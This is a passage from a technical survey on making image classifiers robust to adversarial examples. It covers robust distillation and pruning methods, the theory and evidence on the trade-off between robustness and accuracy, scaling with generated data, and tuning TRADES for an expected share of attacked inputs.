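Here S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, x is the clean image, x′ is the attacked image and α sets the balance between the two terms. D(s, t) = Σ tᵢ ln(tᵢ/sᵢ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Ten PGD steps against the student find the x′ that maximises the second term. This method never uses the true label, whereas the earlier method ARD uses it as the target for clean images and for the attack. *DARD* (2025) also uses the teacher's probabilities on attacked images.

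Suppose the teacher assigns a blurry image of a cat probabilities of 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck", and the student gives the same probabilities under attack. The divergence is then zero, so RSLAD does not push the student to change its output. Training on the true label would keep pushing the probability of "cat" towards 1. A small network may be able to reach that only by memorising the image, which does not make it more robust on new ones.

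Zi and colleagues report these CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255:

| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES (the teacher) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| ResNet-18 | PGD, no teacher | 83.38% | 45.83% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES, no teacher | 81.93% | 49.23% |
| ResNet-18 | RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% |
| MobileNetV2 | PGD, no teacher | 82.48% | 46.32% |
| MobileNetV2 | TRADES, no teacher | 80.57% | 47.17% |
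| MobileNetV2 | ARD | 83.20% | 48.34% |
| MobileNetV2 | RSLAD | 83.40% | 50.17% |

The MobileNetV2 student came within three points of its much larger teacher and beat TRADES on both measures. But RSLAD trained for 300 epochs, while PGD training, TRADES and ARD kept their original schedules, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

### What the teacher costs

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), which introduced ARD, points out that one teacher can serve many students. Training a teacher for only one student is hard to justify. A WRN-34-10 teacher, for example, would take far more computation to train adversarially than a ResNet-18 student, because it needs about 12 times as much arithmetic per image.

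A teacher that is downloaded rather than trained still has to process every training image. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, one RSLAD update of a ResNet-18 student takes about 37 billion operations per image, and the WRN-34-10 teacher adds 13 billion, or 36%. The WRN-94-16 that held the earlier CIFAR-10 record would add about 100 billion, nearly three times as many as the student uses.

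### Strong teachers, weak students

A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 with several teachers from RobustBench:

| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Transferable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 (Chen) | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% |
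| WRN-70-16 (Rebuffi) | 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% |
| WRN-94-16 (Bartoldson) | 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% |
| WRN-28-10 (Gowal) | 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% |

TRADES without a teacher reached 46.46% in the same study, so two of the four teachers gave worse results than no teacher. The last column is the share of training images on which an attack on the student also noticeably shifts the teacher's probabilities. On the other images, the teacher still gives the correct class a probability near 1, so its soft label is almost the same as the true label. Teacher size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the worst teacher was the smaller WRN-28-10.

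Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to images that the student cannot learn robustly. They trained 60 networks of each type with six robust methods and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong: 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. The student memorises noise when the teacher is confident about these images, but not when the teacher is uncertain. They prove this for a simplified two-layer network, and their experiments on real images are consistent with it.

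A buyer can use this to choose a teacher before distilling. Adversarially training the small network once shows roughly which training images it can't learn. The best candidate is a robust teacher that spreads its probabilities over several classes on those images.

SAAD, from Lee and Chung's 2025 paper, is an option when only an overconfident teacher is available. It gives more weight to images on which the teacher is uncertain under attack. With the WRN-94-16 teacher, it raised ResNet-18 to 84.27% clean accuracy and 50.34% under AutoAttack. That is a large improvement on RSLAD, but Pan and Yao got 82.36% clean accuracy and 50.49% under AutoAttack on a similar network, using PGD training with weight averaging and no teacher. So on CIFAR-10, this teacher's main benefit is about two points of clean accuracy.

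Distillation looks better on Tiny-ImageNet, where SAAD reached 57.16% clean and 23.42% robust accuracy, compared with 48.07% and 19.77% for Pan and Yao's PGD run. The teacher was trained on generated images, and distillation probably passes some of the benefit to the student.

### Pruning with the robust loss

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. However, the damage from removing a weight depends on how sensitive the loss is to that weight, as well as on its size. A small weight that matters little on clean images may matter a great deal under attack.

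Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, therefore let adversarial training choose the weights:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Freeze the weights and give each one an importance score, initially proportional to the weight.
3. Train the scores on adversarial examples for 20 epochs. The forward pass uses only the weights with the largest scores, but the backward pass updates every score, so a removed weight can return.
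4. Delete the low-scoring weights and train the rest adversarially for another 100 epochs.

HYDRA's scoring step adds only 10% to the computation needed for pruning by weight size. On a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, the full network had 51.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy was 47.7% after pruning by size and 49.5% after HYDRA. With 99% removed, it was 34.1% after pruning by size and 41.7% after HYDRA, while an equally sparse network trained from scratch reached only 24.6%.

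Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, retested published methods with AutoAttack and found that PGD had often overstated robustness, by as much as 6.4 points. Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By size | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| By size, with a rate for each layer (LAMP) | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
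| HYDRA | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| HARP | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| FlyingBird | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |

Giving each layer its own pruning rate, with no extra training, closed half to four fifths of the gap between pruning by size and HYDRA. Much of the harm therefore comes from pruning every layer at the same rate, and less from using size as the criterion. HARP and FlyingBird optimise the rate for each layer. HARP also started from a stronger full network (49.48% against HYDRA's 46.92%).

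Pruning individual weights makes a network smaller to store but not necessarily faster, because ordinary chips gain little from scattered zeros. Removing whole filters does make it faster. The best method for this, TwinRep, achieved 44.30% robust accuracy on ResNet-18 with 90% removed, but only 78.41% clean accuracy.

Networks tolerate less pruning when the task is harder or the architecture is already compact. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, removing 95% of a ResNet-50's weights with HYDRA cut its accuracy under PGD from 32.0% to 21.4%. On CIFAR-10, the compact MobileNetV2 had only 26.4% robust accuracy after losing 99% of its weights.

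Storing the remaining weights in 8 bits is a safer way to save memory. Sehwag and colleagues found that it cut memory use by a further factor of four and lowered clean and robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point each.

Pruning and distillation can also work together. In *Lightweight Neural Networks for Adversarial Defense*, Yadulla, Konda and colleagues prune a robust network and then retrain it with a teacher. The abstract reports results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the experiments section describes Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, so the method needs an independent test.

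### One GPU-day for a phone

Suppose a team has one graphics card for 24 hours, and MobileNetV2 is the slowest model its phone can run fast enough. The table uses published CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255. Training times marked "est." assume 70 seconds per PGD epoch, as Pan and Yao measured on a ResNet-18.

| Route | Network | Training time | Fast enough? | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
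| TRADES, no teacher | MobileNetV2 | 2 h per 100 epochs (est.) | Yes | 80.57% | 47.17% |
| RSLAD, downloaded WRN-34-10 | MobileNetV2 | 8 h (est.) | Yes | 83.40% | 50.17% |
| SAAD-C, downloaded WRN-94-16 | MobileNetV2 | 13 h per 100 epochs (est.) | Yes | 85.16% | 49.34% |
| TwinRep, 90% removed as filters | ResNet-18 | 2 h per 100 epochs (est.) | Probably | 78.41% | 44.30% |
| HYDRA, 99% of weights removed | ResNet-18 | 4 h (est.) | Doubtful | 72.21% | 38.80% |
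| Adversarial fine-tuning | WRN-28-10 | 8 h, reported | No | 88.15% | 51.7% under PGD only |

SAAD-C is a version of SAAD that also trains the student to match the teacher on clean images. It needs at least two teacher passes per update, which makes it slow. The rows come from four studies with different training recipes, so differences of a point or two between them mean little.

RSLAD with a downloaded teacher is the best choice here. It takes a third of the day and improves on TRADES by about three points on both measures. Training the teacher as well would take about another 23 hours for 100 epochs, which would exceed the one-day budget. SAAD-C is worth considering if clean accuracy matters more, but fewer than 200 epochs of it fit in the day.

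With ImageNet-sized images, training time becomes the main limit. Jeddi and colleagues took 32 hours to fine-tune a ResNet-50 for ten epochs. Assuming they used ten attack steps, a single-step attack would cut each update from 11 passes to two and the run to about six hours, but anyone using it would have to watch for catastrophic overfitting.

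## Why robustness costs accuracy

An undefended ResNet-18 classifies 93.02% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. A similar network trained with PGD and weight averaging classified 82.36% correctly, making about two and a half times as many mistakes on unaltered images. Researchers disagree about whether this loss has to happen. If the task makes it unavoidable, a defender can only decide how much accuracy to give up, but if the cause is too little data or a poor training method, a better defence could avoid it.

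### How large the loss is

Papers on robust networks rarely give the clean accuracy of a comparable undefended network. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench:

| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to the best undefended model | Gap to the same architecture, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.49% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
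| CIFAR-10, L2 radius 0.5 | 91.79% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.61% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.12% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is the better estimate of how much robust training reduces accuracy, because the best undefended models often have different architectures and more training data. It covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found an exact match. For most of the others, Bunzel used a related architecture, which is less reliable. The substitute baseline for the leading CIFAR-100 model works out to 95.34%, which is the related architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rather than CIFAR-100.

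The accuracy lost to robustness has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2020 had a mean clean accuracy of 60.25%, and those published in 2024 had a mean of 77.35%, while the best undefended accuracy rose only from 90.2% to 91.0%. At least part of the earlier loss was therefore avoidable.

### A task that forces a trade-off

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has one strong feature, which equals the correct label with probability p and the opposite label otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

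Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the correct sign 99.87% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can move every feature by ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift the weak features' mean from +0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class, and their average predicts the right class only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

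Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

This holds for every classifier, provided that p is at least 0.5 and less than 1 and that ε is at least 2η. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 19 = 0.19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy. The argument runs as follows:

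1. In unaltered data, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 5% of examples, and the weak ones are right.
2. Siding with the strong feature in those examples is a mistake. A classifier with at most 1% clean error can do so in at most a fifth of them, since 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2.
3. Under attack, the weak features always indicate the wrong class. The strong feature is still right in 95% of examples, and it contradicts the weak ones in all of these.
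4. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from the ones in unaltered data, so it again sides with the strong feature at most a fifth of the time. That gives 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.

In the remaining 5% of attacked examples, all the features indicate the wrong class. A classifier could get these right only by misclassifying unaltered examples where all the features agree, which would gain less accuracy on attacked examples for each error in its 1% allowance.

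More training data would not help, because the limit applies even when the distributions are known exactly. A classifier can instead ignore the weak features and be 95% accurate with or without an attack. The five-point loss comes from the choice of p, which Tsipras and colleagues describe as fairly arbitrary, so it doesn't predict the loss on real images.

Their experiments are consistent with the theory. A linear classifier trained normally to separate handwritten fives from sevens gave weight to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.20% without adversarial training to 89.64% when the training perturbations were limited to 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. However, a shortage of data could produce the same pattern.

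### Real classes are far apart

The example depends on classes that overlap once the attacker has moved them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images are like this. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looked for the closest pair from different classes:

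| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest pair, both training images | Closest pair, test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Subset of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For the last two datasets, they first set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

An attacker can turn two images into the same image only if they are at most 2ε apart. On CIFAR-10 that is 16 brightness levels, while the closest two images from different classes are 54 levels apart. Yang and colleagues proved that whenever classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier exists that makes no mistakes, with or without an attack. It compares the input with every possible image of every class and chooses the class of the closest one. An attacked cat image is at most eight levels from the original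 and at least 46 levels from any image in another class.

They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply, because it requires overlapping classes and a perturbation budget as large as the distance between the class averages. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply, arguing that even if a perfect classifier exists, networks may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when adversarial training removes those features.

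The proof also assumes a classifier that has every possible picture of a cat, including the one it is about to classify, which no real classifier has. If the classifier has only a training set, a new picture of a cat may be much further from the nearest cat in that set than from the nearest dog. Yang and colleagues also measured distances only between sampled images, so closer pairs from different classes may exist, though they must be rare.

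### Why training doesn't find the classifier

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves that a perfect robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. In the paper's example, every input has many large features, each randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination. Another feature gives the label directly, but it is so small that an attacker can erase it.

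A plain classifier can reach 100% clean accuracy using only the small feature. A robust one has to learn the rule that links combinations of the large features to labels, and the label for one combination gives no information about the others. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. The learner has to guess the rest, so on average it can't reach 51% robust accuracy.

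The rule is deliberately unlearnable, and real images are more regular. Prach and Lampert prove that if a robust classifier exists and pixel values are bounded, enough training data always solves the problem, because giving each image the class of its nearest training image then works. But for CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, their formula guarantees success only with about 10^3,700 images, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

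CIFAR-10 does contain small features like the one in their example. Prach and Lampert ranked the 3,072 directions in which its images can vary by the variance along each. A plain network still reached about 85% accuracy after they removed the 512 strongest directions, which left only about 2% of the variance. A plain network trained on only the 16 strongest directions, which hold 72% of the variance, reached about 43%.

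They then removed only the 17th to 512th strongest directions. Plain training still reached 86% accuracy, but certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 was only 35%. With all the directions available, one of their Lipschitz networks certified 61.7% of images at that radius. Robust training therefore seems to depend on medium-strength features that plain training can do without.

These networks were large enough to fit the training set robustly. One was certifiably robust at an L2 radius of 1 on nearly every training image, but did much worse on test images. Yang and colleagues found the same gap with PGD training on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack was about 93% on training images and 44% on test images. The immediate problem is therefore that robustness learned on training images doesn't generalise to new ones.

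Some low-overhead techniques help with this. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to TRADES. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 85.55% to 86.43% and accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 46.63% to 49.01%. On house numbers, the gains were 2.3 and 8.0 points. With ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4. Theoretical work on simpler two-class problems by Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, also suggests that when data are scarce, the way a method keeps its model simple matters more as perturbations grow.

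### How too little data lowers clean accuracy

A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy, but it's less obvious why training on correctly labelled attacked images makes a network less accurate on clean ones. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen even in linear regression.

Suppose the true rule adds the first and third of three inputs, so its weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). We then add a second correct example, (1, 1, 0) with output 1, to represent an attacked image. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1).

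The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was right, is wrong by 0.5. If the second input varies much more than the first in real data, with a variance of 10 rather than 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. With enough varied examples, only the true weights would fit and the problem would disappear.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between plain and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite, with adversarial training sometimes helping clean accuracy when images were few and beginning to hurt it as the training set grew. Both could be right if the gap first widens with more data and then closes, as it does for small perturbations in a concurrent theoretical analysis that Raghunathan and colleagues describe.

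Robust self-training uses unlabelled images to provide the missing data:

1. Train a plain network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled ones.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this never increases clean error. On CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 unlabelled images:

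| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Plain, extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images reduced the clean-accuracy gap between plain and PGD training from 7.9 points to 4.6. The PGD result without extra images seems to be the original one from Mądry and colleagues, so a newer training recipe may explain part of the improvement. Clean accuracy with TRADES rose similarly, from 84.0% to 89.7%.

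### Generated images and larger networks

Later work replaced unlabelled photographs with images from generative models, which can supply almost any number. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much this helps. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images and fitted the formula

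loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The loss combines errors on clean and attacked images. E is the part that remains however large the network and dataset become. Both B and E are higher when the generated images are less realistic. The formula also predicted the results for two image generators that they had left out of the fit.

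With realistic images, the best use of extra compute is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. Earlier teams had used networks that were too large for their datasets. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point more than the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and used the same training compute.

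The largest run, which used 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different generated images and the real training set, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% under AutoAttack. Image generators of this kind are trained on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, so those images evidently contained useful information that ordinary adversarial training did not extract. The shortage of data is therefore partly a weakness of the training method.

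The largest run took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, at least 5,000 times as many as a 100-epoch run of ten-step PGD training on a ResNet-18. Stalder and colleagues fitted a line to published results of this kind, in which accuracy under AutoAttack rises by about 4.2 points for every tenfold increase in training compute.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports a similar logarithmic pattern for network size, with the attacks' success rate falling by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. However, that rate is an average over random changes, masks and image corruptions, so we can infer little from it about robustness to AutoAttack.

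The best CIFAR-10 result in Bunzel's July 2026 survey is still 75.28%, which MeanSparse reached using Bartoldson and colleagues' network. Nearly all the computation behind that result went into training the network. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

### When the attack changes what people see

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited realistic data. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images, which they call invalid, no longer match their labels. An invalid image can be ambiguous, with no clear object, or deceptive, such as a picture labelled "horse" that both a person and the network would now classify as another animal.

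Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. On average, the people classified about 64% of these images correctly. If they also got the other 7,371 images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. Without them, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and people's would be 96.46%.

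The 90% ceiling is a rough estimate. People were about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions of the same images, so they would have missed roughly 300 of them without any attack. Those misses account for about 3 of the 9.5 points by which people fell short of 100%. The formula's limit is also uncertain, because it is an extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10^30 operations, a billion times the compute of their largest run. The agreement between the two figures may therefore be partly luck.

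Yang and colleagues measured the distances between CIFAR-10 photographs and found none of another class within eight levels of a given image. An attacker can still draw a new picture within that range that looks like another class. Such invalid images don't contradict the measurements, which cover only existing photographs. The perfect classifier that Yang and colleagues describe would keep the original label even when people no longer agree with it. The benchmark rewards this, although a user would hardly want it.

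Attacks used in training can also produce invalid images, which no longer match their labels, as Bartoldson and colleagues saw in preliminary tests. Training on a picture that now looks like a deer but is still labelled "horse" could plausibly lower clean accuracy, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

### What causes the gap on CIFAR-10

At a budget of 8/255, the task itself probably accounts for about seven points of lost robust accuracy, because about 7% of images are invalid. It seems to have little effect on clean accuracy. The best robust network reaches 93.68% clean accuracy, while undefended WideResNets reach 95% to 96%, so the task can explain at most about two points of that loss. The gap might be larger if the undefended network were trained on the same generated images.

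The effects of data and network size are easier to see by comparing networks trained under different conditions:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | None | 82.36% | 50.49% |
| WRN-28-4 | 6 million | 1 million | 87.44% | 58.28% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 1 million | 88.96% | 61.60% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 20 million | 90.12% | 64.40% |
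| WRN-94-16 | about 360 million | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The largest improvement for the compute used comes from the first million generated images, together with longer training. WRN-28-4 has fewer parameters than ResNet-18, but its accuracy is five points higher on clean images and nearly eight points higher under attack. Making the network six times as large adds 1.5 points on clean images and 3.3 under attack. Using twenty times as many generated images and six times as much training adds 1.2 and 2.8 points, respectively. These gains are approximate because the studies used different training recipes, and a generator that imitates CIFAR-10 may help less on other photographs.

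The best network still scores about 17 points below people on valid images. Closing this gap with more data and larger networks alone would be impractical, so most of the improvement has to come from better methods. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes what a better method might have to change. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about ten.

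The set of images that a network classifies as cats fills so much of the space of images that almost every picture is close to it, and a small change is enough to move a picture into the set. Across 18 networks, those with fewer directions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust had far more directions than photographs do. This is a correlation, and it doesn't explain how to train a network with fewer directions.

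### How far cheap training can follow

On a ResNet-18 without extra data, low-compute training now performs almost as well as more compute-intensive training. Under the same test protocol, Pan's single-step method with weight resets is within 0.04 points of PGD training with weight averaging.

Using fewer attack steps can't do much to close the remaining 23-point gap to the record network. Using one step instead of ten cuts compute by a factor of 5.5, but the record run used at least 5,000 times the compute of an ordinary one. According to the line Stalder and colleagues fitted, using the saved compute for a longer run or a larger network would add about three points.

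Using a modest amount of generated data is a more realistic goal. The WRN-28-4 run took roughly six times as much compute as 100 epochs of PGD on a ResNet-18. With single-step attacks, it would need about as much compute as that PGD run, if the generated images were already available. If the single-step version lost only two or three points, it would still reach about 55% under AutoAttack. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and catastrophic overfitting could prevent that result.

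When inference uses most of the compute, training a smaller network for longer makes sense. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the ideal size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more training compute.

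## Setting the balance between robustness and accuracy

No current method makes a network robust without some loss of clean accuracy, so a defender has to decide how much to give up. The right amount depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm each kind of error does.

### How common attacks have to be

If attackers alter a share q of all inputs, the expected accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

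In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 benchmark, the single-step method GAT, which uses a penalty to smooth the loss around each image, reached 85.10% clean accuracy and 49.15% under AutoAttack. NuAT, another single-step method, reached 80.98% and 50.10%. GAT is 4.12 points better on clean images and 0.95 points worse on attacked ones, so it has the higher expected accuracy unless q, the share of images that are attacked, exceeds 4.12 / (4.12 + 0.95), or about 81%. An undefended network with, say, 95% clean and 0% robust accuracy has higher expected accuracy than GAT until q reaches about 17%.

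| Share of inputs attacked | Undefended | GAT | NuAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.1% | 84.7% | 80.7% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 81.5% | 77.9% |
| 20% | 76.0% | 77.9% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 52.7% | 53.2% |

This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that attackers pick images at random. Under those assumptions, most services should leave their networks undefended, because few can expect attackers to send as many as one input in six.

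Suppose misclassifying an attacked image does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, because it lets a forged document through. The undefended network then loses its advantage over GAT when 2% of images are attacked, or 0.2% if the harm is a hundred times as great. With tenfold harm, NuAT overtakes GAT when 30% of images are attacked, instead of 81%.

An attacker who can choose the image needs only one that works. If attacks on different images succeeded independently, three tries against GAT would succeed at least once 88% of the time. In practice the attacker can do better, because the vulnerable images are predictable. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with four different methods. More than 80% of the test images fooled either all four networks or none. Adversarial examples that fooled one network also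 tended to fool the others, so an attacker can train their own robust network, find images that defeat it and submit only those.

Against such an attacker, any of these networks could have close to zero accuracy on the altered images it receives, whatever its benchmark score. Robust accuracy is a better guide when the attacker must use a particular image, such as a photograph of one product. The attack share isn't fixed either, since people will probably attack more often if every attempt works.

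### The training budget and the clean loss

A defender can adjust the balance in five main ways:

| Control | To try a new setting | Extra work at inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget ε | Train again | None |
| Weight on the clean loss | Train again | None |
| β in TRADES | Train again | None |
| Average of standard and robust weights | Blend the weights and test | None |
| Mixture of two networks' outputs | Change the mixture and test | A second network |

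The simplest control is the perturbation budget used in training. Raising it from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered the clean accuracy of Teymourian and colleagues' N-FGSM networks by about eight points, a needless loss for a buyer who expects only small perturbations.

The test budget should match the attacks the buyer expects, even if the network was trained with a different budget. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of one kind of PGD-trained network under AutoAttack was 63.90% at 4/255, 46.74% at 8/255 and 13.70% at 16/255. Halving the usual test budget of 8/255 therefore makes the same network look 17 points more robust.

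Some methods vary the perturbation budget within the training set. DAAT sets it for each image using a normally trained network, with a reported accuracy of 88.31% on clean images and 44.32% under AutoAttack. PART reduces it for pixels that have little influence on the prediction, and its reported accuracies are 83.77% and 41.41%. Plain PGD training reached 82.92% and 46.74% in Wang and colleagues' runs. Compared with PGD training, DAAT seems to be a viable option, as it gains 5.4 points of clean accuracy and loses 2.4 points of robustness. PART gains less than one point of clean accuracy and loses about five points of robustness. These comparisons are rough because the training recipes differed.

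Another control is to train on clean and attacked images together, with the loss

w · L(x) + (1 − w) · L(x′)

where x′ is the attacked image. Setting w to 0 gives PGD training and setting it to 1 gives ordinary training. The clean image needs its own pass, which raises the computation for ten-step PGD from 11 passes per update to 12, but for a single-step method from 2 to 3.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, tested a mixed loss of this kind on CIFAR-10 and got 85.25% accuracy on clean images and 45.89% under a 20-step PGD attack. Their own method, TRADES, needs the same computation and reached 84.92% and 56.61%. They reported only one setting of the mixed loss, but the gap of nearly 11 points in robust accuracy makes TRADES the better starting point.

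### TRADES

TRADES comes from splitting the robust error, which is the share of images that some change within the budget causes the network to misclassify. Leaving the image alone counts as one of the allowed changes, so every such image belongs to exactly one of two groups:

- **Natural error:** the network misclassifies the unaltered image.
- **Boundary error:** the network classifies the unaltered image correctly, but an allowed change moves it across the decision boundary.

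Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error. It is 14.90% + 35.95% = 50.85% for GAT and 19.02% + 30.88% = 49.90% for NuAT.

The split also simplifies the attack-share calculation. A natural error counts whether or not anyone attacks, while a boundary error counts only under attack, so

expected error = natural error + q · boundary error

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between natural error and boundary error with inputs spread evenly along a line, where the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can always push an input into the next stripe, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% natural error and no boundary error. The constant classifier has the lower expected error when attackers alter more than half of the inputs.

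Counts of errors have no useful gradient, so TRADES replaces them with smooth losses:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image x with label y. D measures how much the network's output f changes under attack, so lowering D pushes the decision boundary away from the image. The attack in the second term doesn't use the label. It has to start from a tiny random change, because D is at its minimum at the original image, where its gradient is zero.

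If D counted boundary errors exactly, the right value of β would be q, which can't exceed 1. But D is only a substitute, so a buyer has to find β by experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several values and tested it with 20-step PGD at 0.031, or about 8/255. The last column applies the attack-share formula to their results:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Better than the row above if q exceeds |
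|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 14% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 27% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 34% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 49% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 61% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 75% |

The first increase in β raises robustness by 11 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than two points, while the last raises robustness by 0.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2. On handwritten digits the choice of β hardly matters, since raising it from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

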